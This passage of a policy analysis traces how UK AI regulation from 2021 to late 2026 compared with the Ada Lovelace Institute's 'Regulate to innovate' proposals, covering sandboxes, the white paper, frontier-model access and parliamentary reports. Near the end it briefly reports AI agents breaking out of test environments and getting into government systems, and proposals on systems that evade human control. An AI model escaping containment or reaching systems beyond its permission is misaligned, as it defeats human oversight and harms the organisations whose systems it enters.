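They doubted that this would work as well for AI. Biomedicine has strict and well-defined routes into practice, so a regulator knows whom it is supervising. Almost anyone can build or use AI, it is used in many more fields, and its effects can spread faster and further. The UK market is also small compared with the EU's, so an AI company gains less from a British regulator's approval than from a European regulator's. The UK could not be first either, because the European Commission had already published a draft law.

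Many participants therefore thought that the UK was unlikely to lead on the substance of AI rules. Some thought it might still lead on process, by giving companies better guidance and support than other countries did. The sandbox studies support this idea, since a case officer gives companies this kind of help. But other countries can easily copy such support. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to Hellmann and colleagues, and the participants accepted that sandboxes no longer made the UK special. They added that good regulation might attract start-ups but would not keep them as they grew unless the UK also offered finance, research and a suitable legal environment.

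### The opposing case

In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government commissioned and published in January 2025, the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford instead asked whether regulators do enough to promote innovation. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* quotes his concern that they may "lack the incentives to promote innovation at the scale of the government's ambition". Regulators have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving a product that causes harm but hardly notice when they prevent a useful one.

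Clifford shared some of the institute's ideas, including more money for regulators and greater use of sandboxes. He also wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation, with measures such as how long they took to make licensing decisions. He suggested that, if this failed, the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could issue trial licences that overrode a sector's rules, and would take on liability for the risks. Farmer and Parker proposed no such power for their central function.

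Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that under Clifford's plan a regulator that put people's rights before innovation might be "sidelined and overridden". The transfer of liability could also leave the public paying for a failed experiment while the company kept the profits from a successful one. The FCA, an existing regulator, invented the sandbox without a central body to overrule it, which suggests that Clifford was too pessimistic. But one of the FCA's stated aims for the scheme was to attract investment to fintech, and a regulator that sees its job only as preventing harm might never have tried it.

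The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, raised a different objection on 6 December 2026, telling the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, if it passed a law to slow or regulate it (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also feared that if the UK created a new regulator, its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could lose its early access to American tools.

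Reynolds and the Ada Lovelace Institute both start from the fact that the UK is a small market. Farmer and Parker feared that British sellers would lose foreign customers if the UK's rules were too weak, while Reynolds feared that strict rules would drive foreign suppliers out of the British market. Both could be right, in which case the UK would do best with rules close to those of larger markets, since a supplier that already meets similar rules elsewhere has little reason to leave.

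Reynolds described the loss of access as a possibility, and whether it would happen depends on how much the UK market is worth to the companies. The GDPR is a rough comparison. The apps that disappeared around the time it took effect accounted for only about 3% of use, so the most popular products mostly stayed. But only a handful of companies make frontier models, so losing even one could matter a great deal. The Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Depending on voluntary access is also risky, because a company can withdraw it with or without a law.

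Reynolds's objection applies to only part of what the institute proposed. He was talking about duties on the companies that build the most advanced models, and a statutory power to inspect their systems could provoke the reaction he feared. But a code for lenders would place most of its duties on British firms that the FCA already supervises. If an American developer withheld information and a lender had to stop assessing loans with the developer's model, Britain would lose only that use of the model.

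## How much of the report did UK policy adopt?

Ministers adopted the outline of the 2021 model, with general principles, a central team and existing regulators doing the detailed work. They left out most of its legal force, and they gave regulators little money to make up for that.

### From policy paper to white paper

The white paper came out more than a year late. Before it, in July 2022, the government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, with six principles that regulators would apply in their own fields. The paper described AI by two characteristics rather than a fixed definition. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn patterns from data in ways that can be hard to explain, and autonomous, meaning they can act without a person directing each step. The principles would have no statutory force at first, and ministers had not decided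 whether a new body should oversee the arrangement.

The white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, cut the principles to five:

- safety, security and robustness;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

Regulators would apply the principles using their existing powers. The government would provide "central functions", including assessing risks across sectors, looking ahead to new ones and checking whether the framework worked. After a trial period, ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would then have to consider a principle but could decide against it for good reason. Farmer and Parker had proposed a similarly mild duty to take general rules "into account", but they wanted Parliament to enact those rules and regulators to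 turn them into enforceable codes.

In the loan example, the white paper's approach would mean that the FCA considered contestability when it supervised the lender. But a rejected applicant would gain no new right, and the vendor that built the scoring tool would have no new duty.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the government said it had started building the central function inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It asked regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and offered them £10 million for skills and tools. Shared equally among 90 regulators, that would be about £110,000 each, enough for one or two specialists for a year. The Commons science committee called the sum clearly insufficient that May. The government also put off the "due regard" duty.

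Labour won the July 2024 election and promised binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful models. By early December 2026, it had not introduced a bill to impose them.

### Why ministers waited

In 2023 the government justified delaying legislation by arguing that a law written then would soon be obsolete. The Ada Lovelace Institute answered in the New Statesman a week after the white paper, comparing AI rules to the rule about which side of the road to drive on. That rule is simple, it has not held back car design, and people could hardly use cars without it. The comparison works for general rules of the kind the institute wanted, such as a right to contest an important automated decision, because they need not mention any particular technology. It works less well for technical requirements, which do go out of date.

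In the 2024 response, ministers accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, but wanted to understand the risks better first. This is a sensible reason not to write detailed rules, but it raises the Collingridge dilemma, because a regulator that waits for clear risks may act too late.

By December 2026 the argument was about foreign suppliers. Besides warning about losing access to frontier models, Jonathan Reynolds pointed out that companies in the United States and China do most of the frontier development, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He thought this limited what a British law could do alone.

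### The nine recommendations compared

"Regulate to innovate" mostly recommended only that the government "consider" a measure. The comparison below uses the stricter test of whether the government adopted the measure.

Much of the information about later UK policy comes from two parliamentary reports. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the Lords, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after an inquiry that began in July 2025. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinises the business department for the Commons, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November.

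| Recommendation | What the government did by 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define AI and let Parliament scrutinise the definition | Described AI by two characteristics | No general definition in statute | Partly adopted |
| 2. Central function overseeing domain-neutral statutory rules | Set up a central team, with principles that had no legal force | Still no such rules, and the team's place in government is unclear | Partly adopted |
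| 3. Sector codes of practice | Asked regulators for plans | No general duty to write AI codes | Not adopted |
| 4. Money for analysis and enforcement | Offered £10 million | Over 100 technical experts work at the AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator | Partly adopted |
| 5. Money for experiments, foresight and public involvement | Paid for a joint advice service for firms and began work on future risks | Officials are planning for incidents involving AI agents | Partly adopted |
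| 6. Formal structures for joint work | Kept the voluntary regulators' forum and planned a steering committee | No single body coordinates AI regulation | Partly adopted |
| 7. New powers, including inspection | Gave Ofcom powers over online platforms | Regulators cannot test AI systems before release | Partly adopted |
| 8. Use of influence over standards | Backed a national AI Standards Hub | The AI Security Institute is working on technical standards | Adopted |
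| 9. Stronger laws for outside scrutiny | Told departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, without a new law | MPs still find whistleblower protection insufficient | Not adopted |

The government adopted one of the nine recommendations, partly adopted six and did not adopt two, but this count makes the policy look closer to the proposed model than it was. The gap is widest in the second and third recommendations, the core of the proposal. The government created the team that was supposed to look after the rules without creating the rules, and it never required the codes. It carried out the recommendation on standards most fully, but this owed little to the institute, because the government had already promised to pilot a standards hub in its National AI Strategy, published two months before "Regulate to innovate".

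The government funded AI expertise, but mostly outside the regulators. Farmer and Parker wanted people who could audit an AI system and then enforce the law against its owner. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has the technical staff but no legal powers, so it relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily with its tests. A regulator such as the FCA has legal powers over lenders but may lack the staff to examine their models.

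### What became of the central function

Andy Burnham abolished the science department when he became prime minister in July 2026. Its work went to the Cabinet Office, an enlarged business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Ministers then divided responsibility for AI, as Koopman (2026) described in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. The business department took growth, investment and infrastructure. The prime minister's office took the AI Security Institute and the use of AI in the civil service, while a taskforce under Lord Vallance would drive overall strategy. The culture department became responsible for the Information Commissioner's Office. In September ministers admitted that they still had not assigned responsibility for a few policy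 areas.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Koopman and Ball, 2026) lists who took over what but doesn't mention the central function, and it is unclear whether the function survived as a team. Vallance's taskforce could take over some of its work, but driving a national strategy is a different job from maintaining rules and advising every regulator on them.

The central function seems to have been weak before the department closed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but nobody coordinates their work. Its inquiry was nearly finished when Burnham took office, so this finding mostly concerns the old arrangement. The reorganisation probably did not remove a working coordinator, though it may have made one harder to build.

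Ministers justified the change by saying that technology is not a separate sector of the economy. Farmer and Parker agreed with that premise, so they wanted existing regulators to write the detailed rules. They also thought spreading the work made a strong centre more necessary. Ball worried that the government had spread AI policy so thinly that no one could grasp it.

### How the institute carried on the argument

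The Ada Lovelace Institute kept pressing for legislation after 2021. Its *Briefing on AI White Paper* (2023) links to "Regulate to innovate", and the New Statesman article that followed repeats the report's central claim that regulation is a "prerequisite" for innovation. In that article the institute welcomed the five principles and the idea of central support, but complained that the white paper gave regulators, developers and deployers no new reason to act on the principles. It was also unclear who would enforce them in recruitment and employment, which have no comprehensive regulator.

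The institute developed this criticism in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023 with 18 recommendations. The report identified large areas where regulation was partial or missing, including parts of the private sector, education and policing, and government departments' use of AI to decide benefits or detect tax fraud. The institute also commissioned lawyers to test existing law against hypothetical cases. They found that people often had no realistic way to use their legal rights, because they might not know enough about the system to complain and might not be able to afford a court case.

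In 2021, Farmer and Parker had argued mainly from the structure of the system that regulators working separately would leave gaps. By 2023 the institute could say where the gaps were and how they would affect a worker or a claimant. It also asked for an AI ombudsman, which the 2021 model did not include, to take up complaints from people with nowhere else to go.

The biggest change concerned foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that other companies build products on. Farmer and Parker had expected AI to become more general, but they wrote a year before ChatGPT. In 2023 the institute addressed some of its recommendations to the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. It also wanted the law to require developers of these models to report information to the government. Such a duty would help with the weakest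 point of the 2021 design in the loan example, which was how it dealt with the firm that trained the underlying model.

### Did the report influence policy?

Officials from the Office for AI had observed the institute's workshops, so it had an opportunity to influence policy. Sixteen months after the report, the government's white paper proposed central functions to look for risks across sectors and support existing regulators. Both the ideas and the name are close to what Farmer and Parker had recommended.

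The timing makes it less likely that the institute's work led directly to the government's commitment to a central function. If the workshops had persuaded officials, the July 2022 policy paper would probably have proposed one, but in that paper ministers had yet to decide whether one was needed. They committed to it only after hearing from many other organisations, so the institute may have influenced the decision, but as one of many contributors.

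Most of what ministers adopted also had other likely origins. The National AI Strategy had already raised the possibility of cross-sector principles and promised to look at whether regulators had enough capacity. The AI Council had asked for well-funded regulators in January 2021. The five principles built on the OECD's. In July 2022 the Alan Turing Institute published a study of regulators' shared need for AI expertise, commissioned by the Office for AI, which also proposed a common hub. The Turing had helped to found the Ada Lovelace Institute and sent people to its workshops, so the two bodies' advice was not wholly independent. People who attended both the workshops and government meetings could have passed on ideas without anyone citing a report.

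"Regulate to innovate" differed from most other advice in proposing statutory rules, compulsory codes, inspection powers and legal protection for outside critics. The government adopted almost none of these. It took up the ideas that had the most supporters and cost the least. The simplest explanation is that officials knew the report and found parts of it compatible with a policy they were already developing. Internal papers or testimony from those officials could still show that it had more influence. The national AI Standards Hub lists the report in its catalogue, but this shows only that people working on standards can find it.

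### The argument in late 2026

The human rights committee's September report comes closest to reviving the 2021 model. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee asked for a bill that would cover every stage of an AI system's life and give everyone in the supply chain duties based on their role and the size of the risk, with lighter rules for low-risk systems. People would have to be told when AI was being used in ways that could significantly affect them. Farmer and Parker had recommended or discussed nearly all of these measures.

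The committee went further in two ways. It wanted to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk, whereas Farmer and Parker had recorded a disagreement about bans without settling it. It also called for a single independent regulator with power to write codes of practice and punish offenders. Most participants in the 2021 workshops had doubted that a new regulator should write detailed rules, since hospitals and banks need different ones. The committee argued that the existing system is fragmented and lets developers pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their products. Five years of voluntary coordination have strengthened its case. But a new regulator would still need to understand hospitals and banks, and the committee's announcement gives no detail on how it would share the work with the bodies that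 already understand them.

The government had two months to respond to the committee, and had not done so by 17 November. In September, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had written to the chair of the business committee that he was keeping the full range of possible interventions "under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

In October the government turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and would update the law that protects essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would "explore" strengthening the bill to deal with new AI risks, including systems that evade human control. They would also look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. These proposals were still under discussion,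 and the government had not published any clauses on AI.

Like the 2021 model, such powers would rely on existing regulators, which already enforce cyber security law in their own sectors. They would otherwise be much narrower. A hospital might have to report that an AI agent had disrupted its systems, but an employer whose software unfairly rejected job applicants would have nothing new to report unless the software also threatened an essential service.

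In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan argued, as Farmer and Parker could have, that Britain needs expert institutions as well as laws. He said that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. Unlike those inspectors, however, the AI Security Institute has no laws to enforce.

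The business committee started from nearly the same claim as "Regulate to innovate". In *Guardrails for growth*, it argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that trust depends on managing the risks. It also used OECD figures to estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, a calculation Farmer and Parker had not attempted. The committee said that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, had damaged trust. Those incidents are good reasons for distrust, but they don't show whether distrust is what keeps businesses from using AI.

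The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain a model before release, make companies report incidents or halt a deployment. It also wanted better protection for whistleblowers, as Farmer and Parker had in their ninth recommendation. Most of the gaps concern companies that build frontier models, while the 2021 report was mainly about organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The committee came closest to the general rules the institute wanted when it suggested a framework of digital rights, with remedies, alongside a duty on developers to prevent harm.

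On 30 November the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, questioned Burnham in Parliament. Burnham said countries must agree on the core principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Byrne wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Byrne has an interest in believing this, and Burnham quoted a different source, a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. Even if every country accepted Burnham's principle, a lender could comply with it and still refuse to tell an applicant why its software had rejected her.
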